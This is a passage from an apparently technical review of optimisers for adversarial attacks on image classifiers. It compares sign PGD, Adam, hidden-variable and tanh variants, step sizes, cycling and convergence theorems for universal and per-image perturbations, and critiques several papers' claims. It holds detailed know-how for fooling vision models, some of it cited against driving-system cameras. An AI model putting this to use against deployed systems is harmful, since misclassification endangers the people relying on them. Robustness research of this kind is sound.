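m̂ = g(2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1)

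The second moment doesn't change, because (−g)² = g². On the sixth step m̂ is still positive, at 0.06g, and the projection cancels the outward move. On the seventh it is −0.04g, and the coordinate starts to move inwards, by only 0.04α. After ten steps Adam has moved the coordinate inwards by 0.71α. Sign PGD uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the coordinate inwards from the first step and has moved it by 10α after ten.

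The delay is longer when the new gradient is smaller. If the gradient flips from g to −g/10, Adam's momentum doesn't change sign until the 23rd step, while sign PGD still reverses direction immediately.

Clipping limits the harm. Without a bound, the six outward steps after the flip would carry the coordinate a further 2.4α in the wrong direction, which Adam would then have to undo. With clipping, the coordinate stays at the boundary during those steps. This delay would take up almost all of a seven-step per-image attack, but only a small part of a universal attack with 1,600 steps. The delay can even help when one unrepresentative mini-batch causes the flip.

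Coordinates at the boundary can be a problem without momentum too. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) computes universal perturbations without any training images, and its δ quickly reaches the L-infinity limit of 10. The paper calls further updates after that point "futile" because clipping removes them. It therefore shrinks the whole pattern to the range from −5 to 5 whenever the share of pixels at the limit stops growing, which keeps the pattern but lets later gradients change it. An earlier version of the method did this every 300 iterations, sometimes before the pattern had reached the limit again.

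Still, a pixel may belong at the limit. If the loss keeps rising as δ increases at that pixel, +ε is the best allowed value and clipping correctly holds it there. Clipping cancels only outward updates, so an inward gradient can still move the pixel. Shrinking the pattern helps when some pixels reached the wrong limit early and the gradients at the current δ are too weak or misleading to bring them back.

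### Raw gradients and the hidden variable

Clipping also helps explain why L-infinity attacks usually use the sign of the gradient instead of the raw gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this in per-image attacks. Raw gradients differ greatly in size between pixels, so a step size large enough to change pixels with small gradients pushes those with large gradients far beyond the limit. Clipping then brings them back to the limit, which discards the size information that was the reason for using raw gradients.

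For example, let α = 1,000 and ε = 10, and let two pixels start at zero with gradients of 0.001 and 0.1. The step moves the first to 1 and the second to 100, which clipping cuts to 10. If the second pixel's next gradient is −0.02, the update of −20 moves it from the upper limit of 10 to the lower limit of −10, although its two gradients have a positive sum.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by keeping a second copy of the perturbation that they never clip. Call the hidden copy h. Each step computes the gradient at the clipped perturbation and adds it to the hidden copy:

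h ← h + α · ∇loss(x + clip(h))

The attack outputs clip(h) at the end. In the example, h for the second pixel goes from 100 to 80, so the pixel stays at +10. The only overhead is the memory for h. A pixel's position depends on the sum of all its past gradients rather than on its last clipped value.

One experiment compared three updates on a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, using CIFAR-10 test images, a perturbation bound of 8/255 and seven steps. A grid search set the step size for each update.

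| | Sign PGD | Raw gradient | Raw gradient with hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy after step 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| Attacked accuracy after step 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% |
| Attacked accuracy after step 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |
| Pixels at the boundary after step 7 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

Raw gradients start well but fall behind sign PGD after the third step, and many pixels stay near zero. With the hidden variable, raw gradients end slightly ahead of sign PGD. Sign PGD started from a random point and the other two methods from zero, but this hardly affects the result. When sign PGD also starts from zero, it reaches 43.27%, compared with 42.88% for raw gradients with the hidden variable.

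Yang and colleagues attribute sign PGD's advantage over raw gradients to its larger changes to the perturbation, which bring more pixels to the boundary. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on how much one step can raise the loss, and doesn't show that larger changes raise it more. Their measurements are also evidence against the explanation. In the seventh step, on a scale of 0 to 255, the average pixel moves by about 0.8 under sign PGD, 1.2 under raw gradients and 0.4 with the hidden variable. The hidden-variable attack is the strongest, yet it moves pixels least and has fewer of them at the boundary than sign PGD does. A high share of pixels at the boundary is therefore a poor indicator of attack strength.

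The hidden variable has a small but consistent advantage. Across 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it reduced accuracy more than sign PGD in 17 and tied in two. The median gap was about a third of a percentage point and the largest was 1.15 points. Plain raw gradients also beat sign PGD in four of the 19, so they don't always fail under clipping.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the gap shrank as the attack went from 5 to 10 to 20 steps. Yang and colleagues also modified Auto-PGD, a sign-based attack that adjusts its own step size, by using the hidden variable for the first two of its 100 steps. Across 11 models, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points, with no change on one of them. The hidden variable therefore makes little difference in a long white-box attack.

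The hidden variable had a much larger effect on transfer. Yang and colleagues generated perturbations with a ten-step attack on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested them on other undefended models. The hidden variable raised the success rate by 3.5 to 14 percentage points over sign PGD, though it was slightly less successful on the ResNet-50 itself. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, for instance, success against VGG19 rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

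There is little independent evidence that the hidden variable outperforms PGD. A 2025 survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, repeats the finding but relies on Yang and colleagues' own experiments, which covered neither universal perturbations nor Adam. In a universal attack, the hidden variable would add up gradients over many mini-batches, which might stop one unusual batch from moving a pixel off the boundary. But it would also give full weight to gradients from early in the run, when δ was very different. After 100 steps that each push a pixel outwards by ε/10, the hidden variable is at 10ε, and it takes more than 90 steps of the same size inwards before the pixel moves. With Adam's momentum, in which old gradients decay, it takes seven steps.

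### Replacing projection with tanh

An attacker can avoid projection altogether by writing the perturbation as

δ = ε · tanh(w)

and optimising w, which can take any value. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so δ always stays inside the L-infinity ball. Each perturbed image still needs a separate clip to the valid pixel range. The formula enforces a box and doesn't by itself enforce an L2 budget.

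Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a version of this for per-image attacks, using tanh to keep pixels between 0 and 1. They were looking for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, so their box was the pixel range and not a budget. They compared three ways of staying inside it, all with Adam:

- Projection clips the pixels after each step. They warned that this can work poorly with momentum, because clipping changes the point from which the next step starts.
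- Clipping inside the loss lets the variable pass the limit but feeds the model a clipped image. Beyond the limit the derivative is zero, so a pixel can get stuck there even when moving it back would help. The hidden variable of Yang and colleagues avoids this by applying the gradient at the clipped point directly to the unclipped copy.
- The tanh formula smooths out the clip, so the derivative shrinks gradually and never reaches exactly zero.

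On 1,000 MNIST cases (images of handwritten digits) with randomly chosen target labels, the best loss function succeeded every time with all three methods. The average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss, where smaller is better. Projection did as well as tanh, so the expected trouble with momentum didn't show up. However, each run had 10,000 iterations, so a delay of a few steps would have little effect.

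The tanh formula has its own difficulty near the bound. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is the gradient with respect to δ multiplied by

ε(1 − (δ/ε)²)

This factor falls to 19% of its value at δ = 0 when δ reaches 0.9ε, and to 2% at 0.99ε. It slows plain gradient ascent twice, because it shrinks both the step in w and the change in δ that a given step in w produces. At 0.99ε, the same gradient moves δ only about 0.04% as far as it would from zero. Strong L-infinity perturbations tend to have many pixels near the bound, so an early mistake in those pixels can be slow to correct.

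Adam removes part of this penalty by dividing by the recent size of the gradient. If the gradient with respect to w has long been small, m̂ and √v̂ are both small and Adam takes steps of normal length in w. But v averages over many past steps, so soon after a pixel approaches the bound, √v̂ still reflects the earlier, larger gradients and the steps in w are short. If a pixel's gradients keep pointing outward, its w can also grow large, and it then has to shrink again before the pixel can move away from the bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(w) rounds to exactly 1 once w passes about 9, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

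In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used this formula when they compared Adam with sign steps, so their test changed both the optimiser and the method of enforcing the bound.

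## Step size, schedule and convergence

Sign PGD moves each pixel value by exactly the step size α before projection, whereas Adam's steps can be shorter or longer than α. Giving both methods the same α therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

### Converting between pixel scales

When pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance is 255 times larger and every gradient is 255 times smaller. To reproduce an attack on the other scale, an attacker has to convert α.

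| Method | From the 0–1 scale to the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|
| Sign PGD | multiply α by 255 |
| Normalised gradient (L2) | multiply α by 255 |
| Adam | multiply α by 255 and divide the constant c by 255 |
| Plain gradient ascent | multiply α by 255², or 65,025 |

When pixel values are converted from the 0–1 scale to 0–255, the step size for plain gradient ascent must be multiplied by 255 twice, once for the longer distance and once for the smaller gradient. A mistake in the conversion can ruin an attack without causing an error message. For example, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, sign steps of 1/255 would need 2,550 iterations to reach the limit.

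Many models also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225 per colour channel on the 0–1 scale. An attacker who adds δ after standardisation has to divide both the budget and the step size by the same standard deviation. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes about 0.14.

The ratio α/ε avoids most of this confusion because it is the same on every scale. It also shows how quickly an L-infinity attack can reverse a perturbation that has the wrong sign. With a sign step of ε/10, a pixel's perturbation takes 10 steps to go from zero to the limit and 20 to go from one limit to the other.

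### Values in use

Stochastic PGD on universal perturbations typically uses a step of 1/255 with a budget ε of 10/255, as in Shafahi and colleagues. Per-image sign attacks use similar ratios. Gowal and colleagues put the usual fixed step at around ε/10, and attacks built for transfer often use ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Larger steps are also common. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses ε/4, as does *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026), which attacks the camera images of driving systems.

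As a starting point for tuning Adam, Gowal and colleagues recommend an initial step size of 0.1, divided by ten after half of the steps and again after three quarters. They found Adam less sensitive to the step size than the sign update. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the same schedule over 200 steps and found that reducing the step size was especially helpful when a model's gradients were a poor guide to where its loss is high.

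| Attack | Budget | Step size | Step size ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic PGD on a universal perturbation | 10/255 | 1/255 | 0.1 |
| Sign attack with T = 10 steps of ε/T | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 0.1 |
| Sign attack, Qin and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | 0.1 |
| Sign attack, Bouzidi and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 0.25 |
| Adam, first half of the run | 8/255 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Adam, third quarter | 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
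| Adam, last quarter | 8/255 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

Under the ε/T rule, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, so the rule suits short attacks in which the sign rarely changes. If the sign is wrong in two steps out of ten, the pixel ends at 0.6ε. The rule works much less well for a universal attack with 1,600 updates, where a pixel whose batch gradients have the right sign 60% of the time ends at only about 0.2ε. A fixed step of ε/10 would move the same pixel far enough to reach the limit many times over.

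### A step wider than the ball

Adam's initial step size of 0.1 is very large for pixel values on a 0–1 scale. An L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value move by 0.031 in either direction, a total range of 0.063. Adam's first step uses the sign of the gradient and moves nearly every pixel value by 0.1. Because this is more than the total range, clipping then sets the perturbation of each of these values to +ε or −ε, wherever it started. A random starting point therefore affects these values only through the gradient computed there.

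Later steps in the first half of the run are nearly as coarse. A pixel crosses from one limit to the other in one step whenever the ratio m̂/√v̂ exceeds 0.63 in the inward direction, so most pixels jump between the two limits or stay at one of them. After the first cut, crossing takes at least six steps of normal length. The last 50 steps of a 200-step run cover a total of about 0.05, less than the width of the range, so they can adjust a pixel but usually can't move it all the way from the wrong limit to the right one.

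Adam's step size of 0.1 is 6.4 times the budget at 4/255, but only a third of it at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST. For a universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255, it is 2.55 times the budget, so the first step again takes nearly every pixel to its limit. A step size of about 0.004 would make Adam's initial steps comparable to those of stochastic PGD.

### Adam's step in an L2 ball

In an L2 attack, Adam's step also depends on the number of pixel values. Its first step moves each of the d coordinates by α, so the length of the step is

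√(α² + α² + … + α²) = α√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. If the step size α is 0.01 and the first step changes each value by about that much, the step has an L2 length of 0.55, which already leaves a ball of radius 0.5. With α = 0.1, the step would be 11 times the radius. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this radius, testing a CIFAR-10 defence at an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

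Rescaling brings δ back into the ball, but a long step still discards much of the earlier progress. Suppose δ has length 0.5 and Adam takes a step of length 0.55 at right angles to it. After rescaling, δ points 48° away from its previous direction. With α = 0.001, the step has length 0.055 and turns δ by only 6°.

An attacker can make the first step a tenth of the radius by setting α = ε/(10√d). This gives about 0.0009 for the CIFAR-10 example and about 0.5 for a universal perturbation on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale. The normalised-gradient step doesn't need this correction because its α is already the length of the whole step.

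### Cycling under a fixed sign step

Sign PGD with a fixed step size may never converge. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.3, but the step size is 1 and the change starts at 0. The first step takes the change to 1, the next takes it back to 0, and it keeps alternating between the two, never getting closer than 0.3 to the best value.

An attack that starts at zero with a step of ε/4 can change each pixel by one of only nine amounts, from −ε to +ε in steps of ε/4. If the attack computes the exact gradient, its next position depends only on its current one. There are finitely many positions, so the attack must eventually return to one it has visited, and it then repeats the same loop. This could take an enormous number of steps, but Doldo and colleagues found that per-image attacks often start cycling after fewer than 100.

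The observed cycles all occurred on the boundary of the L-infinity ball. A common case is an image whose nearest misclassified version lies just outside the ball. Clipping holds some pixels at the limit while others alternate between two values, so δ jumps between two points on either side of the best allowed point. Cycles of length two were frequent, and cycles of length four or more were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

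To detect a cycle, their program stores a hash of every δ, a short code computed from its values, and stops when a hash repeats. A second test compares the signs of the gradients at successive steps. In one CIFAR-10 example with a cycle of length two, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled at about 0.7. Each entry is +1 or −1, so this means that about 15% of the signs changed at every step.

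Doldo and colleagues ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on 12 defended models. Stopping at the first repeated δ left the attacked accuracy unchanged and saved 42% to 92% of the iterations on five ImageNet models and 46% to 96% on CIFAR-10. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2%, because few attacks entered a cycle within the step limit. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every model.

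Once the iterates cycle, more steps of the same size are useless, but the image may not be robust, because a smaller step or another starting point may still lead to an error.

The test for an exact repeat applies to a universal perturbation if the attacker computes the gradient over the whole dataset. It doesn't apply when each step uses a new random mini-batch, because the same δ can then lead to a different step. With Adam, a repeated δ doesn't guarantee the same next step either, because that step also depends on the two running averages.

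### Auto-PGD's halving rule

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, keeps the sign step but reduces α when progress slows. It starts with α = 2ε, enough to cross the whole L-infinity ball. At certain checkpoints it halves α if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and Auto-PGD didn't halve the step there.

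After halving the step size, Auto-PGD restarts from the best perturbation found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoint comes after 22 steps and later ones follow at shorter intervals. It also adds a momentum term that carries over part of the previous movement.

Auto-PGD and the Adam schedule of Gowal and colleagues both begin with steps large enough to cross the ball and end with small ones, but only Auto-PGD uses the measured loss to decide when to reduce the step. In a universal attack, that decision requires measuring the averaged loss on a fixed set of images. Otherwise, a change in loss caused by a harder or easier mini-batch could be mistaken for the effect of a change in δ.

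Croce and Hein argued that Auto-PGD was stronger than PGD because it avoided the cycling caused by a fixed step. Doldo and colleagues compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR models, using 500 steps per image for PGD and five runs of 100 steps for Auto-PGD. PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 gave a lower attacked accuracy on five models, and Auto-PGD gave a lower one on two. On four of the five models where PGD was stronger, the gap was between 7 and 11.5 points. Such large gaps are surprising for two sign attacks that use the same loss, and may reflect a difference in set-up rather than Auto-PGD's step-halving rule. On the other three of the seven models, the attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, so the experiment gives little reason to think that cycling badly weakens a long attack with a reasonable fixed step.

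### Simple problems on which both methods fail

An attack maximises a loss, so the easy case is a concave loss, where every local maximum is global. Maximising a concave loss is equivalent to minimising a convex function. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD* (Karimireddy et al., 2019) showed that sign steps can fail even in this case.

For example, let a and b be the changes to two pixels, and let the loss be

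−|a − b| − 0.1|a + b|

The loss is concave and its maximum is 0, at a = b = 0. If the attack starts at (1.2, 0.8), the gradient is (−1.1, 0.9), so the sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount. Once b exceeds a, the gradient becomes (0.9, −1.1) and the sign step does the reverse, so a + b stays at 2. With a fixed step the attack alternates between two points, and with a shrinking step it settles at (1, 1), where the loss is −0.2. The two sign steps cancel, but the two gradients add up to (−0.2, −0.2), so plain gradient ascent with shrinking steps moves both pixels towards zero and reaches the maximum.

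So lowering α on a schedule doesn't by itself fix sign PGD. Momentum can help, since an average of the two gradients also points towards zero.

Reddi and colleagues give a counterexample to Adam's convergence in which the gradient varies from step to step, as it would with mini-batches. Suppose one pixel change must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradient repeats the pattern −3, +1, +1. The three add up to −1, so the best value is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam's three moves settle at about −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α. The large gradient raises v immediately and so shrinks its own step, but its contribution to v has largely decayed by the time the small gradients arrive. The pixel change therefore increases by about 0.68α each time the pattern repeats and ends at +1, the worst value.

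With the default β₂ of 0.999, Adam handles this pattern correctly because v barely changes within a round. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed decay rates with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. For rates close to 1, the large gradients have to be rarer and larger to cause this failure.

Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v seen so far instead of the current one:

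v_max ← max(v_max, v)

In the example, the denominator stays at its highest value and the moves become −1.05α, +0.35α and +0.35α, which add up to a move in the right direction. However, one unusually large gradient shortens a pixel's steps for the rest of the run.

### The guarantee for steps that only shrink

Tao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to sign attacks. A sign step's effective step size at each coordinate, α/|gᵢ|, rises whenever the gradient there shrinks. Their method replaces the sign in MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, with a multiplier dᵢ that can never rise:

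dᵢ ← min(1/|mᵢ|, dᵢ)

Here m is the momentum, and the update is αₜ · dᵢ · mᵢ followed by projection. The pixel moves by the full αₜ, as in a sign step, when |mᵢ| reaches a new high, and by less when |mᵢ| is below its previous high.

They prove that after T steps

J(x*) − J(x̄) ≤ O(1/√T)

where J is the loss, x* is the best allowed image and x̄ is the average of all the images produced during the run. Halving the bound on the remaining gap takes four times as many steps. The theorem assumes that the loss is concave over the whole ball, that gradients are bounded, that αₜ shrinks as 1/√t and that the momentum factor shrinks towards zero.

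Unlike the attack in the theorem, the one in their experiments returns the last image rather than the average and uses a constant αₜ of γε/T, with γ between 2 and 4. Since dᵢ|mᵢ| is at most 1, no pixel can move more than γε in total. Increasing T only divides this distance into smaller steps, so the theorem's improvement with T doesn't carry over.

The printed algorithm also has a scaling problem. It divides each gradient by its L1 norm, so for a 224 × 224 colour image the average absolute entry becomes 1/150,528, and it caps dᵢ at 1. Steps this small would hardly change the image. The experiments presumably used a different scale, such as dividing by the mean absolute gradient, so the scale is worth checking before implementing the method.

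Tao and colleagues motivate the method with a transfer test. They attacked 1,000 images on ResNet-50 with a budget of ε = 16/255, using the basic sign attack with steps of ε/T, and tested the perturbed images on Inception-v3. The success rate fell from 37.1% with T = 2 iterations to 15.5% with T = 20. They attribute the fall to steps that don't shrink, which cause overshooting or oscillation.

This explanation doesn't fit well, because the step size ε/T was ten times smaller with 20 iterations than with 2. Two other causes seem more likely. With T = 2, each pixel ends at the limit or at zero, whereas with T = 20, a pixel whose gradient changes sign in a quarter of the steps ends at only half the limit, so the perturbation is smaller overall. A finer search may also fit δ more closely to ResNet-50. The attack still succeeded on 99.7% of images on its source model with ten iterations, so the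 fall in transfer is not evidence that sign steps fail to maximise the loss.

The new method transferred better than MI-FGSM. With ten steps on ResNet-50, it raised success from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG16, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on a vision transformer. Both attacks succeeded on every image on ResNet-50, so the test can't distinguish their strength there. Part of the gain may come from larger steps, because Tao and colleagues tuned γ between 2 and 4 for their method, whereas MI-FGSM used the standard ε/T. When they added shrinking steps to MEF, a stronger attack, transfer improved on most models but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% on the same vision transformer.

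### AdaMI

AdaMI, the attack with Adam-like scaling from Tao and colleagues (2025), has a similar guarantee. For a concave loss with bounded gradients and a step size of α/√t, the gap between the best loss and the loss at the averaged image after T steps is at most a constant times 1/√T. Unlike ε/T, the α/√t schedule doesn't require the attacker to fix the number of steps in advance.

The theorem as stated places no condition on β, the decay rate of AdaMI's average of squared momentum, so it covers β = 0, where Tao and colleagues point out that AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM. But in the two-pixel example above, MI-FGSM with a small momentum factor gets stuck at (1, 1) even when the step shrinks. The guarantee therefore needs an extra condition that stops each pixel's step size from rising and falling with the current gradient.

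The experiments used ResNet-34 as the source model, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The method in the third row below keeps the momentum but divides by an average of squared gradients, as Adam does.

| Success rate on | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 23.4% | 26.0% |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Adam-like variant | 37.8% | 21.8% | 24.2% |

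AdaMI gained between one and two points on these models. The Adam-like variant beat MI-FGSM on three of the seven target models in that comparison and lost on the other four. AdaMI's perturbations also raised the Fréchet inception distance, one measure of how much the images changed visually, from 30.3 to 34.6. Adding the scaling to a stronger attack, NCS, raised its success on Inception-v3 from 62.8% to 64.5%.

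All of these attacks succeeded against the source model on 100% of images. A plot of the source model's loss gives more direct evidence about convergence, with the loss rising faster under AdaMI than under MI-FGSM. This supports AdaMI as an optimiser for single images, but Tao and colleagues didn't test it on universal perturbations.

### Why the loss isn't concave

Both guarantees assume a concave loss. Tao and colleagues justify this by noting that the ball is small and that a successful attack finds a higher loss nearby, but a higher loss at one point does not show how the loss curves on the way there.

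For many image classifiers, the concavity assumption cannot hold. Networks such as ResNet-50 use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the space of images into regions where the output scores are linear functions of the pixels. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss is convex in δ within each region. If the loss were also concave, it would have to be linear there, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is linear only when it is constant. The loss could therefore be concave over the whole ball only if it were constant throughout the ball, and then no attack could raise it. The same is true of the averaged loss of a universal perturbation, because an average of convex functions is convex.

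A convex loss is harder to maximise than a concave one. Its highest value over the L-infinity ball occurs at a corner, where every pixel is at a limit, but other corners can be local maxima. Gowal and colleagues note that the result of gradient ascent therefore depends on the starting point for linear classifiers. In their test of a million random three-class linear classifiers, each with a single input, PGD with two random starts found an error in only 96.16% of the cases where one existed.

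Averaging the iterates, as both theorems do, can also produce a worse perturbation when the loss isn't concave. For example, if the loss is δ² on [−1, 1], the iterates −1 and 1 both maximise it, but their average, 0, minimises it. An attacker should return the best δ found during the run, measured on a fixed set of images, instead of the average.

### The theorem on Adam for universal perturbations

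Bouzidi and colleagues state a theorem about the problem in question here, Adam on one δ shared by many images, and they don't assume concavity. Let F be the averaged loss and F* its maximum in the ball. The theorem states that after E epochs with step size η and batch size B, the smallest squared gradient norm reached during the run satisfies

min ‖∇F(δ)‖² ≤ O((F* − F(δ₀))/(ηE) + ηLσ²/B)

Bouzidi and colleagues' result assumes that F is smooth (its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved), that the variance of the batch gradient is at most σ²/B, and that the attacker projects δ onto the L-infinity ball after each step. They give no proof in the section that states the result.

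The bound can't be right in this form, because the gradient doesn't have to vanish at the best point of a bounded set. For example, a loss equal to δ, for one pixel with a budget of 1, is smooth and has no batch noise. Its maximum is at δ = 1, but its gradient is 1 everywhere, while the right-hand side of the bound goes to zero as E grows. Universal perturbations also usually have many pixels at the limit, with gradients that still point outwards.

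The theorem's other conditions are doubtful too. A ReLU network's loss isn't smooth because its gradient jumps between regions, and clipping images to the valid pixel range and capping the loss both add more jumps. The bound doesn't include either of Adam's decay rates and has the form of a standard result for plain stochastic gradient ascent. The theorem also has no condition that would rule out the behaviour in Reddi and colleagues' counterexample.

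A corrected theorem would replace the gradient norm with a measure that is zero at a constrained maximum. It would still guarantee only a stationary point, where, to first order, no small move within the constraint raises the loss. Such a point can be a poor local maximum or a saddle point, so none of these results guarantees that either method finds the strongest universal perturbation on a real network.

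### Measuring whether a run has converged

An attacker can still check whether a particular run has reached a stationary point. For the L-infinity ball, this requires that each pixel satisfies one of three conditions: its gradient is zero, it is at +ε with a positive gradient, or it is at −ε with a negative gradient. A single number measures how far δ is from meeting them:

gap = ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ

Here g is the gradient of the averaged loss at the current δ, computed over the whole dataset or a large fixed part of it. The first term is the maximum of gᵀz over all z in the ball, and the second is its value at z = δ. The gap is the increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts from moving to the best corner, and it is zero exactly when the conditions hold. For an L2 ball, ‖g‖₂ replaces ‖g‖₁.

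Suppose the budget is 10, δ = (10, −3) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1). The gap is 10 × 0.5 − (4 + 0.3) = 0.7. All of it comes from the second pixel, which could move down 7 more units at a predicted gain of 0.1 per unit.

The gap is computed without a step size and means the same thing for sign PGD and Adam, so it can show that one of them stopped too early. If the gap stays large after the loss stops rising, the step is probably too long, and testing a shorter one takes little compute. If the gap is close to zero, more steps from the same point are unlikely to help, but a different starting point may still lead to a higher averaged loss.

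## Mini-batch noise and the averaged loss

In a mini-batch attack, the gradient at each step differs from the gradient of the averaged loss by a random error, which affects sign PGD and Adam differently.

### Why batch gradients disagree

A per-image attack on an ordinary classifier has no sampling error, because its loss involves only one image. A universal perturbation has to work on many images, which Mummadi and colleagues describe as pulling it in different directions. Brightening one pixel may raise the loss on a photograph of a dog and lower it on a photograph of a ship, so a batch with many dogs gives a different gradient from one with many ships.

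For one pixel value, let μ be the mean gradient over all images and σ its standard deviation across images. The average gradient over a batch of B randomly drawn images also has mean μ, and its standard deviation is σ/√B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves this noise. If σ is ten times μ, the noise in a batch of 100 images is as large as the mean gradient.

Mini-batch noise can grow as the attack succeeds. With a capped loss, images past the cap contribute no gradient, so if nine in ten have passed it, only about 25 images in a batch of 250 determine the step.

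### The majority of batches and the mean

Sign PGD uses only the sign of each batch's gradient, so a large gradient and a smaller one of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the batch gradient at one pixel value alternates between +0.5 and −0.4. The mean is +0.05, so raising the value increases the averaged loss, but sign PGD alternately steps up and down by α and makes no net progress. In Adam, v̂ settles near the mean squared gradient, (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.205, whose square root is about 0.45. Adam's average step is therefore about +0.05α/0.45, or +0.11α.

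Sign PGD can also move in the wrong direction. If the gradient is +0.1 in nine batches out of ten and −2 in the tenth, the mean is −0.11, but sign PGD steps up nine times and down once, so it moves up by 0.8α per step on average. The root mean square of the gradients is 0.64, so Adam moves down by about 0.11/0.64 = 0.17α per step on average.

In the long run, then, sign PGD follows the gradient sign that most batches share, and Adam follows the mean of the batch gradients divided by their root mean square. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a version of the Adam result for linear classifiers trained on one example at a time. As β₂ approaches 1, Adam's total movement over one pass becomes proportional to the mean gradient divided by the root of the summed squared gradients. In this setting, Adam behaves like sign descent when it uses exact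 gradients, but not when it uses single examples. An update that takes the sign of the momentum behaves like sign descent at any batch size, provided the momentum factor is close enough to 1.

The table shows the average step in both examples as a multiple of α, for decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 and batches that arrive in a regular order.

| Batch gradients | Mean | Sign PGD | Sign of the momentum | Adam |
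|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.4 in turn | +0.05 | 0 | +1 | +0.11 |
| +0.1 nine times, then −2 | −0.11 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.17 |

Using the sign of the momentum works best here because it averages the batch gradients before discarding magnitude. If the batches came in random order, it would sometimes step the wrong way, since a momentum factor of 0.9 averages over only about ten batches.

Sign steps are well known to fail in training when gradients are occasionally large. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, give the example of a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Karimireddy and colleagues construct a similar case for a variable confined to the range from −1 to 1, the same kind of constraint as an L-infinity budget. Their remedy, error feedback, stores the difference between the intended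 step and the sign-based step and adds it to the next step, but their convergence proof is for unconstrained problems.

Bernstein and colleagues also prove that the sign of a noisy gradient is right at least half the time if the noise is symmetric with a single peak. They measured the gradients of three randomly chosen weights in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, and found distributions close to this shape. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) calls the assumption strong and says many types of noise violate it in practice. The measurements were of weight gradients, and pixel gradients under a universal perturbation could be distributed differently.

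Larger batches make the noise more symmetric, because gradients averaged over many images tend towards a normal distribution. In the example with one gradient of −2 in ten, merging two random batches into one gives the right sign only 19% of the time, merging ten gives it 65% of the time, and merging fifty gives it 89% of the time.

When mini-batch noise is normally distributed, most batch gradients have the same sign as the mean gradient, so sign PGD and Adam drift the same way, at similar speeds. If the noise has a standard deviation ten times the mean gradient, sign PGD moves by 0.08α per step on average and Adam by 0.10α. The choice of method matters much more when a few batches have much larger gradients than the rest.

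If the goal is to maximise the averaged loss, Adam is preferable in that case because the average includes the rare large gradients. Following the majority could still cause more errors. For example, if the gradient of −2 comes from one image whose loss is already high, increasing the coordinate might lower the averaged loss but make the model misclassify more images. Capping the loss removes some of these cases, which weakens the argument for following the majority.

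### Adam depends on the order of the batches

Adam's long-run drift takes time to appear, because m̂ and v̂ initially reflect only a few batches. In the same example, suppose the batch with gradient −2 comes tenth. The gradient is +0.1 until then, so Adam takes nine full steps up and then a short one down, ending at about +8.7α. If the same ten gradients arrive with the −2 first, Adam goes down on all ten steps and ends at about −3.3α.

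With α = ε/10, the unlucky order takes the pixel 87% of the way to the wrong limit. Returning to zero at the long-run rate takes about 50 more steps, which is a small part of a 1,600-step run but longer than an entire 40-step run. Sign PGD ends at +8α in either order, as long as the pixel isn't clipped along the way.

### How batch size changes a sign step

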